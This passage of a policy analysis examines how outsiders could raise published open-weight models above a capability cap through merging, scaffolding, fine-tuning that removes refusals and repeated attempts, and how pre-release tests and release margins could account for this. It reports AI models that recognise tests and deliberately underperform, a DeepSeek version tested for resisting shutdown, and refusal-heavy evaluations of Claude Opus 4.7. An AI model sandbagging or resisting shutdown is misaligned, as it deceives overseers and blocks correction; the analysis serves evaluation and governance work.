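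Finding a good merge takes some compute. With standard settings, the method that Akiba and colleagues used scored only 35.2%, and a closely related method scored 4.4%, so most of the success came from the search for better settings. If each answer took 300 tokens, the search used about $4.5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. The same number of trials on a model with 32 billion active parameters and 5,000-token answers would take about $3.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or a thirtieth of the threshold. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), free software now runs such searches, and Bayesian optimisation gets competitive results with far fewer trials. A regulator who tries a few merges with standard settings and sees them fail therefore learns little about what a determined outsider could find.

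When Akiba and colleagues added eight irrelevant models to the search, including a German one and a biomedical one, the merged model's score fell from 50.0% to 40.8%, still well above that of the best original model. Fine-tuning the original models on the same 1,069 problems gave at most 43.2%, less than the 50.0% from merging them.

The ten teams' gains would probably not add up if all ten trained for the same purpose. Hitit and colleagues found that independent fine-tunes contain little that merging can add together. If the teams divided the fields among themselves, a merged model could keep much of what each gained, though it might be slightly worse than each specialist. Training the specialists too heavily may also make the merged model worse. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* cites a 2025 finding that this can happen when specialists are trained well past their own best point, although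 that finding concerns image models and an older type of language model.

Merging 90 small, unreported runs would also probably not match one long run of the same total size. In a long run of reinforcement learning, each step builds on what the model has already learned, but parallel runs can't build on each other's progress. Groups could get closer by repeatedly merging their models, sharing the result and training again, but none of these studies tested that. None of them used a model near the frontier either, since the largest models they merged had 70 billion parameters.

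### Tools, memory and the choice of harness

A language model by itself only continues a text. A scaffold runs the model in a loop, passing its output to other programs, returning the results and prompting it for the next step. With tools, the model can run code or search the web. Tools help even with skills the model partly has, because a model that often gets long multiplication wrong can write a line of code that always gives the correct answer.

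A scaffold can also give the model a memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the early steps eventually no longer fit. The scaffold can preserve information from those steps, for example by saving notes to a file or replacing old steps with a summary. If it keeps the wrong information, a capable model can repeat its mistakes for hours.

ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an idea of how much scaffolding can add. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September, Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and on the same day it scored 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference came entirely from the software around the model, so testing with the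 standard harness alone would have missed more than a third of what the model could score.

The comparison doesn't show how much an open model would gain. Astra is a closed model, and OpenAI designed the features and may have trained Astra to use them. A weaker model might fail in the same environments because of problems that a memory feature wouldn't fix. Users of an open model would have one advantage, though, because they control the software that runs the weights and can build such features themselves without waiting for the developer.

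### Harnesses that stronger models build

Writing a good scaffold used to take a skilled engineer. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (August 2026), Qian, Zhao and colleagues had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones. Each strong model received 195 sample questions with answers and a way to call the weaker model. It wrote a scaffold, tried it on the samples, examined the mistakes and revised it. A person then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions from four theory-of-mind benchmarks, which ask what the characters in a story know, believe or want.

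| Set-up | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini without a harness | 48.8 |
| The larger GPT-5.4 without a harness | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with harnesses it built itself | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average of all 57 harnesses | 76.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with the best harness, built by GPT-5.5 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with a harness designed by people | 93.9 |

All 57 harnesses helped, and the best one corrected 1,717 wrong answers while making 105 correct ones wrong. But much of the gain came from ordinary code that the builders wrote after finding regularities in the questions, rather than from better reasoning by GPT-5.4-mini. Accuracy was strongly correlated (0.72) with the share of questions that code answered without the model. In one run with Claude Opus 4.7 as the builder, code answered nearly every question and scored 87.9%, so the weaker model contributed almost nothing.

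The builder's ability had in effect moved into a program of about a thousand lines, which anyone could copy and attach to an open model. This resembles distillation without the training, but it is narrower because the code handles only the kinds of question the builder saw and would not help with an unfamiliar research problem. The rise from 49% to 91% therefore overstates the danger to a cap on general ability. It is more relevant to a cap based on benchmark scores, since a harness like this could push a model's score above the limit without making the model more dangerous.

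The stronger target, Gemini-3.5-flash, gained less. Harnesses from five builders raised its average score from 76.1% to 87.1%, and nearly all of the improvement came on one of the four benchmarks. The harness lowered its score in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark. Qian and colleagues conclude that harnesses recover ability that a model has but uses unreliably, so they help most where the model makes many correctable mistakes.

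Models that make few mistakes on old benchmarks may still have much to gain from a better harness. By definition they fail at tasks above the cap, and some of those failures may be slips that a better harness would correct, though other tasks will be beyond the model. Even the best harnesses averaged only 70% on questions about beliefs nested four deep, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks David believes. Both models tested were closed, but the method needs only a way to send the model questions, so it should work with open models too.

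### Fine-tunes that depend on their scaffold

Training and scaffolding also interact. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026), another August study, tested open models with about 30 billion parameters in four software engineering scaffolds. Most open projects collect their training examples in one of these, OpenHands. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning stage, and mini-swe-agent is only about 100 lines of code. The table gives the percentage of 500 real software problems that each model fixed in a single attempt.

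| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, fine-tuned from it | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA, fine-tuned from it | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1, fine-tuned from it | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, fine-tuned from it | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

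Each fine-tuned model did much worse in at least one unfamiliar scaffold. The Nebius model lost 29 points between OpenHands and mini-swe-agent. SWE-Lego nearly collapsed in OpenCode because the scaffold couldn't read the format of the model's commands. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the losses largely to planning conventions, such as how a scaffold divides up the work, which the model learns along with the skill.

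The claim that fine-tuning causes the differences between scaffolds is weaker than it looks. The base models vary less in percentage points, but Qwen3-32B also starts from a much lower score, and that score fell by 72% between OpenHands and mini-swe-agent. The fine-tuned models also still beat their base model in every combination except SWE-Lego with OpenCode, so the training added skill that carried over to most of the other scaffolds, though the gain was smaller there.

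A tester enforcing a cap could underestimate a model by using the wrong scaffold. Anyone who tested SWE-Lego only in OpenCode would conclude that fine-tuning had made it worse, even though it had gained nearly 24 points in OpenHands. Outsiders can also remove much of the mismatch with little training data. Thangarajah and colleagues fine-tuned a related 30-billion-parameter model on 576 successful examples from Claude Code that included plans. Its score in Claude Code rose from 42.8% to 55.8% when it planned first. It also gained 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-swe-agent, which it had never seen in training.

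### Teams of agents

A scaffold can run several copies of a model, or several different models, and give them separate jobs. One might plan, another do the work and another check it. Thangarajah and colleagues tested a small team of this kind, in which one model wrote a plan and the same 30-billion-parameter model carried it out in Claude Code:

| Planner | Problems fixed, % |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
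| The model itself | 48.2 |
| A much larger open model (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 49.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2 to 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 |

The paper attributes the full 15-point gain from Sonnet's plans to their quality. But planners had up to 500 turns to explore the code first, and the small model did not get this exploration stage when it worked without a plan. A fairer comparison of Sonnet's plans with the small model's own leaves a gain of 9.6 points. Plans from the 480-billion-parameter open model added only one point over the small model's own, so size alone doesn't make a good planner. Opus's plans also helped less than Sonnet's, perhaps because they required more ability than the small model had.

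Most of the gain in this table comes from using a stronger model as the planner. Under a cap, the planner could be at most as capable as the best permitted model, so this kind of gain could lift a weaker open model towards the cap but would be less useful to a model already near it. That model would have to rely on copies of itself, and the comparable figure is the 5.4 points that the small model gained by planning for itself.

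### How far more inference can replace a stronger model

Copies of one model are useful mainly because they can make many attempts. If a model solves a problem in a fraction $p$ of attempts, it needs

$$k = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-p)}$$

independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. That is 22 attempts if $p$ is 10%, 230 if it is 1% and about 2,300 if it is 0.1%. With 30,000 tokens per attempt and 32 billion active parameters, 2,300 attempts take about $4.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. That comes to three H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, and perhaps ten times as many in practice because chips generate text inefficiently. At \$2 an hour, the bill would be somewhere between \$6 and \$60. For that money, a model that almost always fails could match one that succeeds nine times out of ten.

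The catch is that somebody has to recognise the correct attempt. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

If $p$ and $f$ are both 1%, this is about 50%. If $p$ is 0.1%, it drops to 9%. More attempts produce more accepted answers but leave these percentages unchanged, so returns flatten at a level that depends on the checker. A weaker model needs a better checker to reach the same percentage.

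Voting doesn't need a checker, and it lifted R1-Zero's AIME score by nearly nine points. But it picks the answer the model gives most often, which may be wrong. If 40% of attempts are right and no wrong answer gets more than 30%, a large enough vote will almost always pick the right answer, but if 30% are right and 35% share the same mistake, adding votes makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong one.

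Checks help most on long tasks, where the scaffold can apply them at every step. In the earlier example, a model with 95% reliability per step finished a 30-step task only 21% of the time. If the scaffold detects every failed step and allows one retry, and errors are independent, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole task 93% of the time, for about 5% more work. Real checks miss some errors, and some steps can't be undone, such as when an attacker sets off an alarm. But someone writing software or building an exploit on a private machine can repeat most steps as often as necessary.

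The harness experiments are consistent with this. Only 3 of the 57 harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini used voting and only 7 had a separate checking stage, so the gains there came from something else. Testing a harness more often on the sample questions made almost no difference to its final quality. Letting Opus 4.7 think harder while it wrote the harness raised average accuracy from 71.1% at the lowest setting to 85.6% at the highest. More than half of that improvement came between the lowest setting and the next.

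More inference can therefore replace a stronger model where answers are easy to check and the model succeeds at least occasionally. Reinforcement learning works under largely the same conditions, so the gains from the two overlap. A model that training has already made reliable gains less from repeated attempts, and a regulator who estimated the two gains separately and added them would count some of the ability twice. Other combinations reinforce each other, as when Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 to use the tools in Cursor's editor.

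Inference also uses more compute with every task, whereas a successful merge improves the model for everyone who downloads it. If a model exceeds the cap only after thousands of attempts, at first only people with enough chips to run those attempts could get it above the cap. But they could fine-tune the model on the successful attempts and publish the new weights, and the next user might then need only a few attempts.

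## Testing before release how far outsiders could push a model

Gains on other models are only a rough guide to how far outsiders could push a particular one. To find out, somebody has to try pushing that model while the developer can still keep the weights private. Such a test applies the reachable-ability rule, with the testers' budget as the stated effort $E$.

### The procedure

1. The testers choose which outsiders to imitate. Anyone can copy a success, so they should imitate the strongest group likely to try, even if most groups are much weaker.
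2. They set a budget of compute, data and time. At \$2 an hour, \$1 million buys 500,000 H100-hours, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP at 40% of peak speed. To use that up in two weeks, they would need about 1,500 chips running day and night.
3. They improve the model with every method the budget allows, including combinations of training and scaffolding. They run it without the filters of a hosted service, as DeepSeek's own rule on testing also requires.
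4. They compare the best result over many attempts with the cap, allowing for statistical error.
5. They record which methods, data and tools they did not try, so that a regulator can leave room for them.

A test that pushes the model past the cap violates the cap. Testers therefore need isolated machines and strict security for the weights they produce, and they should stop as soon as the model's score exceeds the cap. They would also need an exemption from compute limits, because a \$1 million run is about seven times what the MIRI draft allows for post-training.

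### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI followed much of this procedure before it published the weights of its reasoning model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, but a determined attacker can train the refusals away or train the model directly for harm.

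The team imitated an attacker who had technical skill, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for chip time, but who could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They took a nearly finished copy of the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters, and continued its training with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system. They first trained it to stop refusing, with little or no loss of general ability. Then they trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for hacking, with a browser and a command line.

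They left out AI self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and they thought further fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. This is reasonable for a study of misuse, but a cap on general ability would need to cover self-improvement, because a model that is good at AI research could help people improve other models.

The main comparison was with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In biology, Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did as follows:

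| Test | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to look up | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Lower | Clearly above all three |
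| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated network attacks without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On the long-answer test, the released model scored about 0% because it refused the questions, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert score of about 20%. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the testers had created training data for that weakness.

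After training on 264 easier puzzles, the hacking version scored slightly higher on the professional ones, but the difference was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and stopping too early, problems that are not specific to hacking.

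Wallace and colleagues also had gpt-oss imitate a stronger model's successful solutions and choose the best of several possible next steps. No extra method added more than four percentage points. They estimated from success rates at fewer attempts that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones at least once. That may be feasible for someone searching code for flaws on a private machine, but an intruder on a live network would probably be noticed long before making that many attempts.

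The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the gpt-oss weights. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but didn't significantly advance the frontier. They kept the fine-tuned weights private.

The researchers acknowledge several ways in which they may have underestimated the model. Their training data was small and had gaps. For example, it included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used basic scaffolds and did not try delegating work to helper agents, adding specialised security software or combining the model with others. They also did not restore the documents on dangerous subjects that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. One result suggests that restoring them might not have helped much. OpenAI had roughly halved the biology data for gpt-oss, yet it did about as well in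 biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model without that reduction.

The untried scaffolds matter a lot for a cap, since a different harness added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The seven-figure budget of OpenAI's attacker is also small by later standards. Cursor used an estimated \$24 million worth of compute to improve Kimi K2.5, so a test with OpenAI's budget would not have covered that project.

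### What testers did in 2026

Government testers have so far put more work into measuring open models than into improving them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on July 8, three weeks after Z.ai published the weights. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, which avoided any filters on Z.ai's service, but did not test a version with the trained-in refusals removed, so it calls its findings on misuse a lower bound. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI had it build working exploits step by step.

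AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro that month, also after their release and without special efforts to improve them. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got around this by asking again a few times. On the long network attack, AISI could not tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The difference matters for designing a cap because better memory or planning software might fix the second problem.

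SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in these fields. But with so many refusals, a closed model's low score may be a poor measure of its ability, which makes the comparison with an open model less certain.

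UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights. It is right to publish the assessment first, but four days leave little time to act on a bad result. The testers could also run only some of their hacking tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they based the model's overall hacking score on a single benchmark.

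Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3, announcing the model in August but holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time. The delay let those partners look for problems while Z.ai could still keep the weights private. Strengthening the controls probably achieved less, since users can remove them.

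The model card for Meta's August open-weight model, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers loss of control as well as biological, chemical and hacking risks. Meta also tested its larger Muse Spark before and after applying protections, which separates what the model can do from what it will do. Testing an unprotected version accounts for outsiders removing the model's refusals, but not for what they could add by further training.

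The EU's voluntary Code of Practice similarly requires companies that sign it to let qualified outside evaluators assess their models, including versions with the fewest safety measures, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Companies are exempt if the model has already proved comparably safe or if they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides software for this kind of testing, to evaluate the hidden dangers of open models.

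### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI considered both the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss (the risk it would add to that from models already public) and its absolute risk (how dangerous the model is by itself). It compared gpt-oss with other open models to assess the first and with the "High" level to assess the second.

A good argument for using marginal risk is that if people can already download an equally capable model, refusing to publish another one protects nobody and denies its benefits to researchers and businesses. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because so little can be done about a model once its weights have been released.

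One reason for a cap to rely on absolute risk is that each release permanently raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the cap is 160 on Epoch AI's index, and the best public model reaches 150 after testers have improved it as far as they can. Ten developers then publish one model each, and each model scores one point more than the last after testers improve it in the same way.

Every score has a standard error of 2 points. The standard error of the difference between two models is then $\sqrt{2^2+2^2} \approx 2.8$ points, so a gain has to be about 5.5 points before it is statistically significant. The marginal test blocks only a significant gain over the best model already public. The absolute test requires the top of the 95% interval, which is the score plus 3.9, to stay below 160. If every model scores exactly its true value, the results are:

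| Release | Score after testers' improvements | Gain over the previous best | Marginal test | Top of interval | Absolute test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 151 | 1 | Pass | 154.9 | Pass |
| Sixth | 156 | 1 | Pass | 159.9 | Pass |
| Seventh | 157 | 1 | Pass | 160.9 | Fail |
| Tenth | 160 | 1 | Pass | 163.9 | Fail |

All ten releases pass the marginal test, and the last one reaches the cap. Each developer can truthfully say that its model made no significant difference. Leading open models gained a little over 9 points in the eleven months to April 2026, so the whole sequence would take about a year at that pace. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually push open models to dangerous levels without any single large step.

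The exemption in the EU Code could have the same effect if developers may compare each model with the latest exempted one. A regulator who wants to keep a marginal test could avoid this by comparing every release with one fixed model. In the example, the sixth release would then fail because it is 6 points above the original 150.

### How the tests fail

Tests probably fail most often because testers put in too little effort. GLM-5.3 is a recent example of how much a test can miss. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, since both use the same base model. It also says that scores on exploit-building tests more than doubled and that hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai expected. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* gives Z.ai's own figure of 54.4% on ExploitBench. Five weeks earlier,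 CAISI had measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same test. The figures come from different testers, and Z.ai has data and staff that few outsiders can match. But anyone who had taken GLM-5.2's score at release as roughly the limit of its base model would have been badly wrong within two months.

If a score is still rising when the testing budget runs out, that is a sign that the testers put in too little effort. If each doubling of the budget keeps adding 3 points, an outsider with ten times the budget might add another 10. Another sign is a second team working independently and getting a much better result from the same weights. Small choices can matter too. CAISI's maths scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

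Too few attempts can also hide an ability. If a model fails all ten attempts at a network attack, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model's success rate is below about 26%. An outsider could afford many more attempts. At the prices AISI reports, a run of 100 million tokens costs about \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 1,000 runs would cost about \$46,000 and \$1,200 respectively. Even at a 1% success rate, about ten of those runs would succeed.

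Benchmarks stop being useful when they become too easy. The signs are scores bunched near 100% and models that tie on one test but differ widely on another. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and four other models include both, in percent:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
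| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

The best and worst models differ by only 3 points on the maths test but by 38 on PortBench, so a cap defined by the maths test could not be used to distinguish these models. CAISI also keeps PortBench private, so developers can't train on its questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

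A test can also be too hard. Without hints, both o3 and every version of gpt-oss scored zero on OpenAI's simulated network attacks, so those scores could not show whether fine-tuning had brought gpt-oss closer to succeeding. Partial scores, such as the number of steps completed, help, as does adding tasks with no fixed ceiling. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests ranging from short technical tasks to open-ended searches for flaws in real targets.

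A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. It may refuse, which is easy to spot, or it may answer but do worse than it could, which is harder to notice. Signs of the second include better scores when testers disguise the same tasks as ordinary work, and written reasoning that mentions a test. A sudden jump in scores after a little training on correct solutions is also suspicious, though it can have an innocent explanation, as it presumably did for DeepSeek's V3 base model in maths.

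Reinforcement learning alone may fail to bring out a withheld ability, because a model that deliberately fails every attempt leaves no successes to reward. Testers should therefore also train the model to imitate correct solutions. They also need to change one condition at a time. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's hosted service, which had reasoning on and a filter active, with the published weights run by another company with reasoning off and no filter. If results differ between these set-ups, testers can't tell from the comparison alone whether the filter, the reasoning setting or something else about the hosting caused the difference.

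No test before release can include methods that people invent afterwards. If those methods are better, old weights will get higher scores on the same test. Cursor's progress from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5 may be an example, although extra compute probably explains part of it. A regulator could separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute by repeating the test every few months on the same few published models, with the latest methods but an unchanged compute budget. If their best scores rose by 4 points a year, a model that had to stay below the cap for three years would need to score at least 12 points below it when tested.

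## Setting the release limit below the cap

A published model's margin below the cap needs to cover later methods, improvements outsiders can make on the first day, and errors in the test. These allowances are easier to combine when measured in effective compute, the amount of pretraining that would produce the model's ability using the methods of a fixed date. Each gain can then be expressed as a multiple of compute, like the compute-equivalent gains of Davidson and colleagues.

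### The margin as a formula

Let $C$ be the cap and $R$ the release limit, both in effective compute. Outsiders' training, including distillation and merging, multiplies a model's effective compute by $g_T$, and scaffolding multiplies it by $g_S$. New methods that work on old weights add a factor of $m$ for each of the $Y$ years that the cap still has to last. The factor $u$ allows for measurement error. The release limit is then

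$$R = \frac{C}{g_T \times g_S \times m^{Y} \times u}.$$

Suppose training adds a factor of 5, scaffolding 3 and measurement error 2, and methods improve by a factor of 1.5 a year for five years. The margin is $5 \times 3 \times 1.5^5 \times 2 \approx 230$. If the cap were the ability that a $10^{26}$ FLOP run produces with the methods of late 2026, nobody could publish a model above $4.4 \times 10^{23}$. These inputs are assumptions to show how the formula works, and changing them moves the limit a great deal:

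| Change to the assumptions | Margin | Release limit for a cap of $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 230 | $4.4 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Scaffolding adds nothing that training hasn't already added | 76 | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Training and scaffolding together add 25 | 380 | $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Error factor of 4 | 460 | $2.2 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Methods stop improving | 30 | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
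| Methods improve by 1.2 a year | 75 | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Methods improve by 2 a year | 960 | $1.0 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Methods improve by 3 a year | 7,300 | $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ |
| The cap lasts ten years | 1,700 | $5.8 \times 10^{22}$ |

Multiplying 5 by 3 assumes that training and scaffolding fix different weaknesses. Suppose a model fails 100 problems, of which training alone would fix 60 and a scaffold that checks each step would fix 50. If the two work independently, together they fix 80, because the scaffold fixes half of the 40 that training leaves. If the scaffold only fixes problems that training also fixes, the total stays at 60. The two can also reinforce each other, as they did in Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5. A regulator should therefore replace $g_T \times g_S$ with one joint gain, measured in a worst-case test that uses both.

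Choosing a cautious value for every input also widens the margin more than intended. Suppose the four factors are independent and their logarithms are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, σ. Setting each factor at its 95th percentile puts the logarithm of their product 6.6σ above its median, but the product's 95th percentile is only 3.3σ above. It would be better to state a range for each input and take the 95th percentile of the result. However, the inputs may not be independent. A breakthrough in reinforcement learning, for example, would raise several of them at once.

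The error factor is hard to choose. Repeated measurements reduce random noise, but they don't help if a model does worse whenever it recognises a test. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】機構：DeepSeek新模型安全表現改善，惟仍存失控越權風險* (2026), from a Hong Kong financial news service, describes 34 tests that a Tsinghua University spin-off ran on versions of DeepSeek's models. The October version of V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and the testers worry that its results may not reflect its normal behaviour. They were studying conduct, such as whether the model resisted being shut down, but the same problem would arise in a test of ability. The test would then consistently underestimate the model's ability, and a factor of 2 might not cover the error.

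### How time uses up the margin

In the first example, five years of better methods account for a factor of 7.6, more than any other input. After about eight and a half years at the same pace, their factor would exceed that of all the other inputs combined, because $m$ is the only input that compounds. Outsiders who train and scaffold a model with today's methods raise its capability once, while new methods keep raising it for as long as the cap lasts and the weights stay public.

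A fixed margin is therefore enough for only a limited time. With a margin of a factor of 230, the part that allows for better methods runs out after five years if methods improve by a factor of 1.5 a year, after about three years at a factor of 2, and after less than two years at a factor of 3. A regulator who sees methods improving faster than expected can lower the limit for new releases, but can't widen the margin of a model that is already public.

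A model published late in the cap's term needs a smaller margin. One year before the end of a five-year cap, a margin of 45 would be enough, so the release limit could rise as the end approached. But that works only if everyone knows the end date, and Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until the danger has passed. One condition they suggest for ending it is that the alignment field has a years-long record of solving problems, and they think the whole halt could last decades. For a 20-year cap, the formula gives a margin of about 100,000, which lowers the release limit to $10^{21}$ FLOP. That is a tenth of the size at which their draft starts to require reports of training runs, and it would rule out practically every useful open model.

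The designer of a long cap has to choose between allowing almost no open models and slowing the improvement of methods.

### Restricting research to preserve the margin

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research, although they call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". Models improve through both more computing power and better methods, so a rule that limits only computing power still lets them improve through better methods.

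The most predictable part is steady progress in training efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed to train a model to a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor would have to fall at the same rate. This threshold starts at 16 H100-equivalents, so it would be about 5 after one year and less than one after three. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough to train such a model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

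Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. If an advance of that size worked on published weights, it would shrink a 230-fold margin to 32-fold, leaving just enough for immediate gains and measurement error and almost nothing for the following years. Finally, a way of building AI other than deep learning might need far less compute and make the limits irrelevant.

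Governments would enforce the proposed legal bans on research by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence services. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, because a new method would be a sign of banned research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

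That estimate is plausible for research on training frontier models. It is probably much too low for scaffolding, which takes a programmer, a model and some test questions. Qian and colleagues found that strong models can also write useful scaffolds. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that AI able to do AI research could find more efficient methods and make up for limits on hardware. If the cap were at roughly human level and weights just below it were public, there would be many more capable researchers. The yearly factor $m$ would then depend on the release limit, which is a good reason to set a lower limit for skill at AI research than for other skills.

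Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful abilities, hurt industry, risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections and create powers that a government could abuse, such as tracking researchers. They argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. They also hope the ban will do negligible harm outside AI, even if it has to be fairly broad within the field. This seems optimistic, because a company that trains a model for medical or legal work uses much the same methods as one that wants a more capable general model. Alignment researchers also use many of these methods, and the cap is supposed to give those researchers time.

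### Which advances help old weights

The threefold yearly fall applies to training a new model. An outsider who wants to improve an old one can use only some of the advances behind it:

| Advance | Makes new training cheaper | Improves weights already published |
|---|---|---|
| New architecture | Yes | Hardly, because it usually requires training a new model |
| Better pretraining data | Yes | Only through further pretraining |
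| Better reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Better scaffolds | No | Yes |
| Faster text generation | Partly | Yes, through more attempts for the same money |

This is why the example uses 1.5 for $m$ instead of 3. But nobody can be sure that old weights improve more slowly. Scher and colleagues are especially worried about inventions that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference, because outsiders could apply them to a published model.

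Evidence on the pace is mixed. The boundary that Zhang and colleagues measured kept rising in maths but hardly moved on most benchmarks, while Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became much better at building exploits on an unchanged base model. These results suggest that $m$ is close to 1 for factual knowledge and much higher for skills where a program can check the answer, so the margin would need to be widest in fields like hacking. GLM-5.3's gain may overstate the pace, because it reflects extra training as well as better methods.

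The threefold figure is still useful for estimating which models a release limit would allow. DeepSeek's V3 of December 2024 took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. If the compute needed to reach a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year since then, a model as capable as V3 would take about $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in December 2026. The limit of $4.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in the first example would therefore allow models about as capable as V3 and block most of the leading open models released since.

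A research ban meant only to protect the release limit could exempt research on new architectures and pretraining data. It would have to cover scaffolds and post-training, which are harder to police because far more people work on them. A ban meant to protect limits on training compute would need almost the opposite coverage, because advances that let developers pretrain models with less compute undermine those limits most.

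### DeepSeek's release policy

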